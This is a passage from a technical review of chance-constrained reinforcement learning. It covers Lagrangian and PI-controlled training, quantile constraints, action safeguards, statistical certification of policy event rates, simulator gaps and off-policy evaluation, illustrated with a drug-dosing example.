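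The loop tends to oscillate because $\lambda$ depends on the accumulated excess over all past episodes. It rises for as long as the event rate is above the limit, so it is highest when the rate reaches the limit. The large penalty then pushes the rate below the limit. While the rate stays there, $\lambda$ falls gradually, but it ends up too low and the rate rises above the limit again.

In the dosing example, oscillation is unavoidable if the clinic finds the best policy for each $\lambda$ before changing $\lambda$ again. Suppose, as before, that each high dose earns one unit more than a standard dose, and that policies ignore past events. Ten high doses then earn ten units more than ten standard ones and raise the event probability from 2.0% to 9.6%. Ten high doses are the best plan when $\lambda$ is below about 132 units per event, and ten standard doses are best when it is higher. A plan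 that combines the two doses is never best, because each additional high dose adds slightly less to the probability of at least one event than the one before. The training loop therefore switches between the two plans, using the high-dose plan about 40% of the time, which gives an average event probability of 5%.

Chen and colleagues' convergence theorem shows that the event probability, averaged over the whole sequence of policies, is at most $\delta$ in the long run. The average return falls short of the optimum by at most an amount that depends on the step size and on the optimization error in each round. But the final policy may break the limit. A clinic that stopped the loop at a random moment would have a 40% chance of ending up with the 9.6% policy. It could instead save every policy and draw one at random for each patient, which would meet the limit in the long run under the theorem's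 assumptions.

Those assumptions require the policy to come within a fixed error of maximizing $L$ in every round before $\lambda$ changes, which is hard to verify for a neural network. Chen and colleagues took a single gradient step per round in their experiments. In the navigation task, their two estimators settled at different multipliers, about 20 for SPG-REINFORCE and about 10 for SPG-Actor-Critic. If both had reached the same optimum with unbiased gradients, the multipliers should have been equal. Bias in the two-number critic may explain the difference.

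### Proportional and integral control

*Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2021) treats the oscillation as a control engineering problem. When a heater must hold a room at a set temperature, proportional control sets the heat in proportion to the current error, while integral control sets it in proportion to the accumulated error. Similarly, the penalty method sets the weight on safety according to the current excess of the event rate over $\delta$, while the primal-dual loop sets it according to the sum of past excesses.

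A proportional weight reacts at once but leaves a permanent error. When the policy exactly meets the limit, the excess and the weight are both zero, so nothing opposes the reward. The event rate then rises until the weight is large enough to balance the reward. In the dosing example, this takes a weight of about 132, so with a gain of 10,000 the excess settles at 1.3 percentage points and the event rate at 6.3%. A larger gain reduces the excess but amplifies noise. Even at 10,000, one extra event in a batch of 100 changes the weight by 100.

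Peng and colleagues combine the two. Let $\hat p_k$ be the event rate in round $k$. They compute

$$\Delta_k = \hat p_k - \delta, \qquad I_k = \max(0,\, I_{k-1} + K_S\,\Delta_k), \qquad \lambda_k = \max(0,\, K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\, I_k).$$

The proportional term $K_P\Delta_k$ responds immediately and damps the oscillation. The integral term $K_I I_k$ removes the permanent error, since it stops changing only when the event rate equals the limit or $I_k$ is zero. In the dosing example, a sufficiently large proportional term also lets training settle on a mixture of doses, because the penalty rises as soon as the policy becomes riskier.

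The factor $K_S$ deals with a further problem at strict limits, where the sum can grow much faster than it shrinks. Suppose $\delta = 0.1\%$ and the initial policy has an event in half of its episodes. One round adds 0.499 to the sum, but a round without events subtracts only 0.001, so it takes 499 such rounds to undo the first. During that time the policy remains far too cautious. Integral separation therefore sets $K_S$ to 0 while the excess is above 20 percentage points, to 0.3 while it is between 5 and 20, and to 1 below that.

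They tested the method, SPIL, on a simulated car that earned reward for driving fast and close behind another car. Its gap to that car had to stay above 2 for 40 steps, or four seconds, with a tolerance of 10% in one test and 0.1% in another. They averaged five runs for each method:

| Method | Event probability | Learning and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, gain 12 | Above the limit | Unsafe, so excluded from the reward comparison |
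| Penalty, gain 80 | Smaller error than with gain 12 | Rapid oscillation, worst at the 10% limit |
| Primal-dual | No permanent error | Periodic oscillation at the 10% limit |
| SPIL | Within both limits | Steady, with the highest reward of the remaining three |

A separate comparison used five starting policies chosen because their event probabilities were above 50%. Without integral separation, the policies quickly became too cautious and earned little reward for a long time.

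The paper presents these results as learning curves and does not report final event rates or returns. Its estimates are also imprecise at the stricter limit. Each round uses 4,096 simulated trajectories, so an event probability of 0.1% produces about four events, and the standard error is about half the limit.

SPIL also needs a differentiable model of the environment. Peng and colleagues replace the indicator of whether a trajectory is safe with a smooth function of the trajectory's distance from the limit, then differentiate that function through the simulated trajectory. Under mild conditions, its gradient approaches the true one as the function gets steeper. The smooth function lets near misses contribute to learning. Mestres and colleagues used the smoothed cost in their 2026 robot experiments for the same reason.

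### Quantile constraints

If the adverse event is a total cost above $d$, training can also use the size of the cost. The cost exceeds $d$ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of episodes exactly when its $(1-\delta)$-quantile, the level it stays at or below with probability $1-\delta$, is at most $d$. With a tolerance of 5%, for example, the 95th percentile of the cost must be at most $d$. The difference between this quantile and $d$ measures how far the policy is from the limit, in units of cost.

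Li, Ruan and Geng (2025), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train on this form of the constraint. Let $F_\theta(x)$ be the probability that the cost $C$ is at most $x$, and $f_\theta$ its density. The quantile $q$ satisfies $F_\theta(q) = 1 - \delta$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating both sides and applying the likelihood-ratio formula to the event $C > q$ gives

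$$\nabla_\theta\, q = -\frac{\nabla_\theta F_\theta(q)}{f_\theta(q)} = \frac{1}{f_\theta(q)}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}\{C > q\} \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The density is hard to estimate, so they omit it. Because it is always positive, this changes only the length of the gradient. The update then amounts to subtracting $\lambda$ from the return of every episode whose cost exceeds the current estimate of the quantile. As printed, their formula penalizes costs at or below the quantile, which would push costs up. This is presumably a sign error, since the trained policies ended up near the limit. Their derivation also discounts costs and counts them from every sampled state, so the quantile it controls is not exactly that of an episode's total cost.

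Each update changes the multiplier $\lambda$ by $\eta(q - d)$, so $\lambda$ can rise much faster than it can fall. A quantile of $5d$ early in training raises $\lambda$ by $4\eta d$ per update, while later even a policy with no cost lowers it by only $\eta d$. Tilted Quantile Policy Optimization (TQPO) corrects for this with different step sizes for increases and decreases. The step for increases grows with the share of quantile estimates below $d$, and the step for decreases grows with the share above $d$. As a result, $\lambda$ rises slowly while the policy is unsafe but can fall about ten times as fast once the policy becomes too cautious.

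TQPO was tested on three simulated tasks in which a robot had to reach as many goals as possible in 1,000 steps. Each step with a collision added 1 to the total cost, and the adverse event was a total above 15. The main comparison was with QCPO, a quantile method from 2022 that approximates the quantile by adding a term to the average cost. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Task | Tolerance | QCPO: event rate, return | TQPO: event rate, return |
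|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEnv | 10% | 8%, 8.6 | 11%, 16.1 |
| SimpleEnv | 5% | 3%, 2.1 | 5%, 14.2 |
| DynamicEnv | 10% | 9%, 10.0 | 10%, 14.4 |
| DynamicEnv | 5% | 3%, 3.5 | 6%, 12.5 |
| GremlinEnv | 10% | 8%, 0.33 | 10%, 0.77 |
| GremlinEnv | 5% | 6%, −1.43 | 7%, −0.66 |

Li and colleagues conclude that TQPO satisfies all the constraints, but its average event rate is one or two percentage points over the tolerance in three of the six tests. QCPO exceeds the tolerance in one test. This extra risk could explain some of TQPO's advantage in return, but not all of it. On SimpleEnv and DynamicEnv, TQPO with a 5% tolerance had fewer events and a higher return than QCPO with a 10% tolerance. A third method, which limited only the average cost, kept that average near 15 but had an event in more than 30% of episodes.

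The tilted steps account for part of the gain. They raised TQPO's return from 10.3 to 14.2 on SimpleEnv with a 5% tolerance, and from 5.3 to 12.5 on DynamicEnv. A fixed tilt, with steps of 0.2 up and 0.8 down, gave nearly the same return but an event rate of 8%, because it keeps lowering the penalty too readily after the initial overshoot.

### Estimating future risk before each action

The critic in SPG-Actor-Critic influences only training. Adaptive Chance-constrained Safeguards (ACS), which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, also uses a learned risk estimate to correct each action before the robot takes it. Let $R(s)$ be the estimated probability of a future event from state $s$. An action must satisfy

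$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big] - R(s_t) \;\le\; \phi\big(\delta - R(s_t)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is a concave function with $\phi(x) \le x$. The left side is the expected change in risk, and the condition ensures that the expected risk after the action is at most $\delta$. Under a 5% tolerance, a patient with an estimated risk of 3% could receive a dose that raised it to 5%. If the estimate were already 8%, the dose would have to bring it back down to 5% or less on average, and no such dose may exist.

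ACS first trains a policy with a Lagrangian penalty. The policy proposes an action, and a numerical optimizer adjusts it until the estimate satisfies the condition. The procedure depends on the accuracy of the estimate, which ACS learns without a model of the environment. The argument that the estimate equals the event probability omits the discount factor, so the estimate can understate the risk of late events.

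In simulation, Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared ACS with six other algorithms on four robot tasks, using a tolerance of 20% and 20 evaluation episodes. On Kuka-Reach, where a robot arm had to press a button without hitting a cylinder that represented a person, ACS had a return of −138 and a cost rate of 0.3%. Unrolling Safety Layer, the next safest method, had −179 and 5%, and an algorithm without a safety constraint had −142 and 46%. In a running task, Conservative Safety Critics had a lower cost rate than ACS (0.2% against 1.6%) but a lower return. On Kuka-Pick, where the cylinder moved, ACS was the safest, but its return of −306 was far below Unrolling Safety Layer's −171.

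They also ran 50 episodes on each of two physical robots:

| Method | Arm picking fruit: success, collisions per episode | Humanoid reaching: success, collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 86%, 3.6 | 64%, 1.0 |
| Conservative Safety Critics | 42%, 1.74 | 44%, 0.62 |
| Unrolling Safety Layer | 56%, 0.88 | 52%, 0.48 |
| ACS | 62%, 0.24 | 50%, 0.28 |

ACS had the fewest collisions on both, but these figures do not show whether it met its 20% tolerance. An average of 0.24 collisions per episode means that at most 24% of episodes had a collision, and fewer if some had several. The simulated cost rates have the same limitation.

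The tolerance also had an irregular effect. On Kuka-Reach, tightening it from 100%, which disables the correction, to 20% improved the return from −222 to −138 and cut the cost rate from 5% to 0.3%. Tightening it further to 5% worsened the return to −196 and barely changed the cost rate. The authors chose 20% because it gave the best trade-off, so the tolerance in these experiments was more a tuning parameter than a safety requirement.

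### Back-offs in process control

Chemical engineers handle uncertainty more simply, by training or planning against a limit stricter than the real one. They call the difference a back-off. Suppose a drug's peak concentration must not exceed 10 mg/L, and the actual peak is normally distributed around its predicted value with a standard deviation of 1.2 mg/L. If the controller keeps the predicted peak at 8 mg/L, the actual peak exceeds 10 mg/L in 4.8% of cases, so a back-off of 2 mg/L meets a 5% tolerance.

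In reinforcement learning, the distribution is usually unknown and changes with the policy, so the back-off must be adjusted repeatedly. A typical procedure trains a policy against the stricter limit, simulates many episodes and counts how many cross the real limit. It increases the back-off if the count is too high, reduces it if the count is lower than necessary, and trains again. When the limit applies to the whole episode, an episode counts if it crosses at any step. The policy learns from a measured distance to the limit in every episode, which helps when crossings are rare. However, setting the back-off still takes many simulated episodes, and the back-off will be too small if the simulator understates the variation.

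Petsagkourakis and colleagues combined back-offs with reinforcement learning in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020). Chen, Zhao and colleagues cite this paper as an early example of estimating safety by repeated simulation, which they consider slow.

### When the best policy needs a coin toss

All of these methods search for a policy of a given form, and some forms cannot reach the optimum. In the dosing example, the clinic could only use its full tolerance by randomizing. Shen and colleagues prove that two actions per state are enough. Their constraint is the stricter one described earlier, under which the policy must, from every safe state, stay safe for the next $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. For each action $a$ in a state, let $Q(a)$ be the expected return after taking it and $S(a)$ the probability of staying safe. The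 best policy solves

$$\max_{a_1, a_2, w}\; w\,Q(a_1) + (1-w)\,Q(a_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\,S(a_1) + (1-w)\,S(a_2) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

It takes $a_1$ with probability $w$ and $a_2$ otherwise, and all three may vary from state to state.

Each action can be plotted as a point on a graph with safety on one axis and return on the other. Randomizing between two actions reaches any point on the line between them, and mixing several actions fills in the area they enclose. The highest return at a required level of safety lies on the upper edge of that area, where every point is either a single action or a mix of two. Suppose the clinic gives each patient one dose and tolerates a 0.5% risk. Giving the high dose to 37.5% of patients and the standard dose to the rest produces exactly that risk and an average reward of 0.375. The best policy would never use a medium dose with a 0.6% risk and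 a reward of 0.4, because an equal mix of the other two doses has the same risk and an average reward of 0.5.

When the limit $\delta$ is zero, a deterministic policy is enough. A mixture of actions has an average safety probability of 1 only if every action in it is completely safe, so the policy can always choose the one with the highest return. The proofs assume that the set of actions is closed and bounded, that rewards and dynamics vary continuously, and that a trajectory has zero probability of touching the edge of the safe set without crossing it.

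To compute such policies, Shen and colleagues use the substitute described earlier, a limit $\delta$ on the expected discounted number of unsafe steps. They prove that this limit is conservative if the discount factor $\gamma$ is large enough, $T is small enough, the sets of safe states and policy parameters are closed and bounded, and the limit holds from every safe state. An event within $T$ steps adds at least $\gamma^T$ to the discounted sum, so a limit of $\delta\gamma^T$ always keeps the probability of such an event at or below $\delta$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 5\%$, this stricter limit is 4.5% for ten steps and 1.8% for a hundred.

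The practical algorithm trains many policies with randomly chosen tolerances, then selects two of them and a fixed probability of using each. Shen and colleagues prove that a mixture of two policies can do as well as any larger mixture. The pair is strictly better than the best single deterministic policy in any range of tolerances where return grows at an increasing rate as the tolerance rises. In the dosing example, assigning 40% of patients to ten high doses and 60% to ten standard ones gives an average of 3.98 high doses per patient at a 5% event probability. The earlier plan, which randomizes only the fourth dose, gives about 3.9. The mixture achieves this small gain by exposing some patients to a 9.6% risk and the rest to a 2.0% risk.

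Shen and colleagues report that randomizing also improved existing algorithms on the Safety Gym benchmark under the same limits. But their tools average both return and safety over starting states, so the resulting policies are not guaranteed to meet the limit from every safe state.

### Guarantees for the policy that training returns

Li and colleagues' convergence proof shows that the quantile estimate, the policy and the multiplier all approach their optimal values if training continues forever. The proof requires the three to change at very different speeds, with the quantile estimate fastest and the multiplier slowest. It also requires the Lagrangian to have a single peak as a function of $\theta$, which is generally not the case with neural networks. It covers a plain gradient step, but the implemented algorithm uses a modified objective that stabilizes training. The theorem does not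 bound the error after a finite number of updates, so the event rates above 5% in the experiments do not contradict it.

The corresponding theorem for ACS guarantees safety only asymptotically and assumes that the learned risk estimates are accurate. Chen, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that, without a model of the environment, no method can guarantee failure-free training. Peng and colleagues prove no convergence result for SPIL. The loop of Chen, Subramanian and Paternain meets the limit only on average over its sequence of policies. None of these algorithms therefore guarantees that the policy it outputs has an event probability of at most $\delta$. Lu and Yi's 2026 algorithm guarantees this with confidence $1-\zeta$.

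The event rate measured in the last round of training does not guarantee that the policy's true event probability is below the limit. A policy with a true event probability of 7% has five or fewer events in 29% of batches of 100 episodes. If a clinic with a 5% limit checks each new policy on one such batch and stops at the first that passes, it may well select a policy that exceeds the limit but had few events by chance. The clinic needs fresh episodes to check whether the selected policy meets the limit.

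## Checking that a trained policy meets the limit

To check a trained policy, a clinic can run it unchanged in $n$ new episodes and count those with an adverse event. The clinic uses this count to test whether the policy's event probability is at most $\delta$. If the probability is above $\delta$, the test should have at most a probability $\zeta$ of approving the policy. The test uses only outcomes, so it works the same way for a neural network as for a dosing table.

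### Event-free episodes

Let $p$ be the policy's event probability and suppose that episodes are independent. All $n$ of them are event-free with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a policy that exceeds the limit, this is less than $(1-\delta)^n$. A clinic that approves only policies with no events in $n$ episodes therefore keeps its confidence error within $\zeta$ if

$$(1-\delta)^n \le \zeta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \zeta}{\ln(1-\delta)}.$$

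At $\zeta = 5\%$ the right side is 58.4 for a limit of 5% and 298.1 for a limit of 1%, so the clinic needs 59 and 299 event-free episodes. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. For small $\delta$ the number is close to $3/\delta$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Raising the confidence adds fewer episodes than lowering the limit does. Cutting $\zeta$ to 1% raises the 59 episodes to 90.

The test also rejects many policies that meet the limit. The plan with ten standard doses has an event probability of 2.0%, but it completes 59 episodes without an event only 31% of the time. The plan with three high doses, at 4.3%, does so 7% of the time. A failed test therefore does not show that a policy is unsafe.

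### The bound once events occur

If $k$ of the $n$ episodes contain an event, the clinic can look for the event probability $U$ at which a count of $k$ or fewer would have probability exactly $\zeta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, U^j (1-U)^{n-j} = \zeta.$$

Any probability above $U$ makes such a low count even less likely, so $U$ is an upper bound on $p$ with confidence $1-\zeta$. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound (1934), and it equals the $(1-\zeta)$-quantile of a $\mathrm{Beta}(k+1, n-k)$ distribution, which standard software computes. When $k=0$, it reduces to the rule above. The table gives the smallest number of episodes that supports each limit at 95% confidence.

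| Events seen | Episodes needed for a 5% limit | Episodes needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

Five events in 100 episodes give a bound of 10.2%, about twice the observed rate. The gap narrows slowly with more data. For a 90% chance of passing a test against the 5% limit, the plan with ten standard doses needs a little over 300 episodes, and the plan with three high doses needs about 8,300. The number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true probability and the limit, so it takes many episodes to certify a policy whose event probability is just below the limit.

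*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to test policies that a vendor supplies as a black box. It avoids the more familiar normal-distribution interval because that interval is unreliable for probabilities near zero. After a test with no events, for instance, the interval has zero width, and the clinic would conclude that events never happen.

The Clopper–Pearson bound is somewhat too cautious because counts are whole numbers. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) tightens it by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. After 59 event-free episodes, a draw of 0.5 lowers the bound from just under 5% to 3.8%. This procedure has the stated confidence over many uses, but it is hard to defend in a clinic because two clinics with identical results would report different bounds, and after an event-free test one draw in twenty gives a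 bound of zero.

### Fresh episodes and many candidates

The clinic must fix both the policy and the number of episodes before the test. Episodes from training cannot count toward the test, for the reason given earlier. Seldonian algorithms keep training and test data separate by holding back part of the data for a final safety test.

Changing the number of episodes midway also invalidates the guarantee. Suppose the clinic plans 59 episodes, sees one event, and extends the test to 93 episodes, for which the table allows one event. A policy with an event probability of exactly 5% then passes 7.5% of the time.

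Testing many candidates has a larger effect. If twenty policies all have event probabilities just above 5%, and each is tested on its own 59 episodes, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\zeta$ by the number of candidates. With twenty candidates, each test uses $\zeta = 0.25\%$ and requires 117 event-free episodes instead of 59. The number per candidate grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but every candidate needs its own episodes. The ten-dose example has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ fixed schedules, and testing them all would take 194 episodes each, or nearly 200,000 in total. Choosing one candidate on the training data and testing only that one takes far fewer episodes.

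Correcting for multiple tests can change whether a policy passes. GS and colleagues tested a simulated car under twelve combinations of delay and noise, with an overall confidence error of 10%. They counted an episode as a failure if the car missed its goal or exceeded its safety budget. Without disturbances, one policy failed in 4.60% of 10,000 episodes. Taken alone, this result gives an upper bound of about 4.9% on the failure probability, which meets a 5% limit. Correcting for all twelve tests raises the bound to 5.13%, so they rejected the policy.

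Even with a correct test, the probability that an approved policy is safe depends on the candidates tested. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates have an event probability of 6% per episode and the other ten have 2%. If passing requires 59 episodes without an event, each unsafe candidate has less than a 3% chance of passing. But on average, 2.3 unsafe and 3.0 safe candidates pass, so about 43% of approved policies exceed the limit.

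### Certifying transitions instead of policies

Different policies often face the same risks in a different order, so testing each one separately wastes data. Suppose the clinic knows that the daily risk depends only on the dose. It could then bound the two daily risks and calculate the risk of any schedule. If the bounds are 0.25% for a standard dose and 1.1% for a high one, the event probability with three high doses is at most

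$$1 - 0.989^3 \times 0.9975^7 = 4.9\%.$$

Bounds this tight require roughly 40,000 doses of each kind, or 8,000 courses of treatment. The clinic needed about as many courses to certify this one plan directly, but the two bounds cover all 1,024 schedules, including one the clinic picks after seeing the data.

Lu and Yi do this for a general Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. Their event is a discounted total cost above $d$ in a process that never ends. To make the event finite, they stop counting after $H$ decisions, with $H$ large enough that later costs cannot add more than a small allowance $\nu$. They then round the budget down and the costs up, as before, in units of size $\eta$. The initial budget is $\lfloor (d-\nu)/\eta \rfloor$ units, and the charge for action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$ is

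$$w_t(s,a) = \lceil \gamma^t c(s,a)/\eta \rceil,$$

with $t$ starting at 0. If the rounded budget lasts until time $H$, the true total cannot exceed $d$.

The next step is to estimate the transitions. For each pair of a state and an action, the program draws $n$ samples of the next state and records their frequencies $\hat P_{s,a}$. It then forms a set $\mathcal{C}_{s,a}$ of all distributions $p$ that are close enough to those frequencies:

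$$\sum_{s'} \hat P_{s,a}(s') \ln \frac{\hat P_{s,a}(s')}{p(s')} \le r_n, \qquad r_n = \frac{(m-1)\ln(n+1) + \ln(|S||A|/\zeta)}{n}.$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the observed frequencies become less plausible under $p$. $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $m$ is a known limit on how many next states can follow any state–action pair. The set includes distributions that give some probability to next states missing from the sample, which matters when the missing state is a rare injury. With one state–action pair, two possible next states and no injuries in 299 samples, the general formula gives an upper bound of 2.9% on the injury probability at 95% confidence, nearly three times the exact binomial bound of 1.0%.

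The last step runs the earlier recursion for the probability of exceeding the budget, but with the worst distribution in the set at every step:

$$\bar q_t(s,b) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{C}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, \bar q_{t+1}\big(s',\, b - w_t(s,a)\big).$$

Here $a$ is the policy's action at that time, state and remaining budget, and the values at time $H$ are the same as before. The maximum shifts as much probability as the set allows towards the most dangerous next states. If the true distributions all lie in their sets, no step understates the risk, so the value at the start of the episode is an upper bound on the event probability. Lu and Yi call this bound a Bellman distributional certificate.

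The guarantee can fail only if some true distribution lies outside its set, which has probability at most $\zeta$ over all $|S||A|$ pairs together. If every true distribution lies in its set, the rest of the argument is arithmetic and holds for all policies at once. A problem with 176 states and five actions has 880 distributions to cover but about $10^{123}$ policies that assign one action to each state. A clinic could search all of these policies for the highest estimated return without weakening the guarantee.

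### How many samples the certificate needs

The algorithm considers only policies whose certificate is at most $\delta - \tfrac{3}{4}\rho$, where $\rho$ is a safety margin, and selects the one with the highest estimated return. If no policy qualifies, it returns "unresolved". Having too few samples therefore makes the algorithm return "unresolved" more often, but does not raise the probability that it selects an unsafe policy above $\zeta$.

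Lu and Yi's first theorem states how many samples are enough for a useful answer. Let $\alpha$ be the acceptable loss of return. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the total number of sampled transitions must be at least

$$m\,|S||A| \left( \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3 \alpha^2} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2} \right).$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\zeta$, the algorithm returns a policy that meets the original limit. Its return is at most $\alpha$, plus any planner error, below that of the best policy whose rounded event probability is at most $\delta - \rho$. The first term comes from estimating returns and the second from certifying safety near the limit. Halving the margin quadruples the second term, as with the binomial test.

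An earlier bound by the same two researchers and Chenye Wu grew with the square of the number of states. The new proof needs fewer samples because it compares the probabilities of whole trajectories. The divergences of successive steps add up to at most $H r_n$, so the estimated and true event probabilities differ by at most $\sqrt{H r_n / 2}$, which grows with the square root of the horizon $H$ instead of $H$ itself.

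A second theorem shows that no method can do much better in the worst case. For the safety term, the proof uses a problem in which one action in each state is slightly safer than the others, and the learner doesn't know which. The risk per step is about $1/H$, and the other actions raise it by an amount proportional to $\rho/H$. Telling these rates apart takes on the order of $H/\rho^2$ samples for each action in each state.

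The guarantee assumes that the program can sample the next state after any action in any state any number of times, which is possible in a simulator but not with patients. It also assumes that rewards and costs are known and that the number of possible next states has a known maximum, which rules out continuous measurements unless the designer groups them into categories. The guarantee covers only deterministic policies from a finite class that the designer fixes in advance.

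The theorem also assumes a planner that can find a nearly optimal policy among the certified ones, so it bounds the number of samples but not the computing time. Lu and Yi prove that exact planning is NP-hard even when all transitions are known and deterministic, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Their proof turns the knapsack problem into a decision process in which the policy takes or skips an item in each state. The item's value is the reward, its weight is the cost, and the knapsack's capacity is the budget.

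### The power-storage experiment

Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated power grid with 14 nodes and a battery at one of them. The state consists of the battery's charge, the time of day and the level of demand. The five actions are charging or discharging the battery at either of two rates, and leaving it idle. The cost is the severity of overload on the most heavily loaded line, and its discounted total may exceed 0.30 with probability at most $\delta = 0.15$. The planner chose among 145 policies, and the researchers ran 60 trials at each sample size.

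| Samples per state–action pair | Trials that returned a policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 0 of 60 | Unresolved |
| 1,500 | 59 of 60 | Return of 4.452 |
| 4,000 | 60 of 60 | Best policy found in 52 trials |
| 5,000 | 60 of 60 | Best policy found in all trials, return of 4.464 |

All 599 policies returned in these and the other trials met the limit under the true transition probabilities. With $\zeta$ at 5%, the guarantee allowed some failures, so the certificates were conservative.

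The comparison used a limit on expected cost, set by Markov's inequality at $0.15 \times 0.30 = 0.045$. Even with the true transition probabilities, the best random mixture of policies under that limit has a return of 4.455. When the program had to learn the transitions, the expected-cost method returned no policy until it had 20,000 samples per pair. The chance constraint gained 0.2% in return. The gain was much larger in a smaller artificial problem with eight decision states, where the average return was 4.40 with the chance constraint and 3.91 with the expected-cost limit. Both comparisons measure the looseness of Markov's inequality. A designer who adjusted the expected-cost limit by trial and then tested the result on fresh episodes might lose less return.

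The experiment provides little evidence about the method's main advantage, because 145 candidates are few enough to test one by one. At 5,000 samples per pair, the program used 4.4 million transitions. That would be enough for about 630 episodes of 48 steps for each candidate, which would bound every event probability to within about five percentage points after the Bonferroni correction.

The theorem also does not explain why 5,000 samples were enough. With that many samples and the experiment's settings, $\sqrt{H r_n/2}$ is 41 percentage points. The proof requires it to fall to an eighth of the margin $\rho = 0.0035$, which would take about ten billion samples per pair. The bound describes how the required number of samples grows, but the certificates were far tighter than it implies.

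### Validation without a model

For randomized policies, Lu and Yi give a second algorithm that does not estimate transitions. It trains a policy that can read the time and the remaining budget, using the likelihood-ratio gradient and a limit tightened to $\delta - 2\rho$. It then draws one of the policies from the training run at random and tests it on fresh episodes. For a single constraint, the test uses

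$$M = \frac{2\ln(2/\zeta)}{\rho^2}$$

episodes, rounded up. The algorithm accepts the policy if the observed event rate plus $\rho/2$ is at most $\delta$ and otherwise returns "unresolved". With probability at least $1-\zeta$, any policy it accepts meets the limit, and it accepts every candidate whose rounded event probability is at most $\delta - \rho$.

The safety guarantee depends only on the fresh episodes, so it holds even if training goes badly. The guarantee for training is weaker. Training comes close, on average, to a policy that no small change would improve, provided that several smoothness conditions hold and the initial policy already meets the tightened limit. The resulting policy may be far from the best one, and it may fail validation.

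On the artificial problem, with a limit of 13%, training used 168 million episodes and validation used 602,267. The observed event rate was 12.62%. Adding the margin of 0.175 percentage points gave 12.79%, so the algorithm accepted the policy. Its return was 4.30, below the 4.40 of the best deterministic policy and the 4.51 of the best randomized one that the researchers found. The last policy of the training run had a return of 4.36 and also met the limit, so the random draw lowered the return slightly. The validation formula also requires more episodes than necessary, because it allows for the variance of an event with probability one half. The exact binomial bound would give the same margin with about 97,000 episodes.

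### From the simulator to the ward

Almost all of these tests need more episodes than a clinic can supply, so researchers run them in simulators. The resulting certificate applies only to the simulator. If real patients bleed more often than simulated ones, the bound can be false for real patients no matter how many episodes are simulated, because $\zeta$ accounts only for sampling error.

GS and colleagues measured how much small changes in a simulator affect a policy's failure rate. One policy for the simulated car, trained with a Lagrangian penalty, exceeded its safety budget in 3.0% of episodes, and in 11.7% when its observations were slightly noisy. For a policy trained without a safety penalty, a mild change in the layout of the course raised the rate from 19.5% to 90.9%. A third policy, for a four-legged robot, passed the test with a failure rate of 0.8%, but slight observation noise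 raised that rate to 92%. None of those failures involved exceeding the safety budget, so the policy would have passed a test that counted only adverse events, even though the robot could no longer do its task. GS and colleagues therefore certify a policy separately for each level of disturbance and report the range in which it passes, which is useful only if the differences between the simulator and the real world fall within that range.

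### Evidence from past records

A clinic can avoid the simulator by using records of patients whom doctors have already treated. The difficulty is that those patients received the doctors' doses, not the policy's. Importance weighting corrects for this by counting a patient more if the new policy would have been more likely than the doctors to choose the recorded actions. With $\pi$ for the new policy and $\pi_b$ for the doctors' behaviour, the weight of patient $i$ and the estimated event probability are

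$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{\sum_i w_i \mathbb{1}_{A,i}}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

*Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) uses this weighted form for returns on intensive-care records. Because the ratios multiply, few patients retain any weight after several decisions. Suppose doctors had chosen each of ten daily doses by a coin toss, and the clinic wants to check one fixed schedule. One patient in 1,024 received that schedule, and the rest have zero weight. About ten of 10,000 records match, and if none of those ten patients had an event, the 95% bound is 26%. The clinic would need about 60,000 records to find 59 matching patients.

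Researchers measure this loss by the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, which equals the number of patients when all weights are equal. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied drug treatment after stroke in 44,894 patients, with only two decisions per patient and six possible treatments. The effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), one learned policy had an effective sample size of 1.0 out of 500 because a single patient carried nearly all the weight. An event rate estimated from those records would be close to 0% or 100%, depending on whether that patient had the event.

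The alternative is to fit a model. Fitted Q-evaluation uses the records to estimate what would happen if the policy chose the remaining actions, working backwards from the last decision as the recursion for event risk does. It can use patients whose treatment matches the policy at only some decisions, but its estimates are wrong where the fitted function is wrong. It is still better than relying on a learning algorithm's value estimates for its own policy, which in Rhee's data were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

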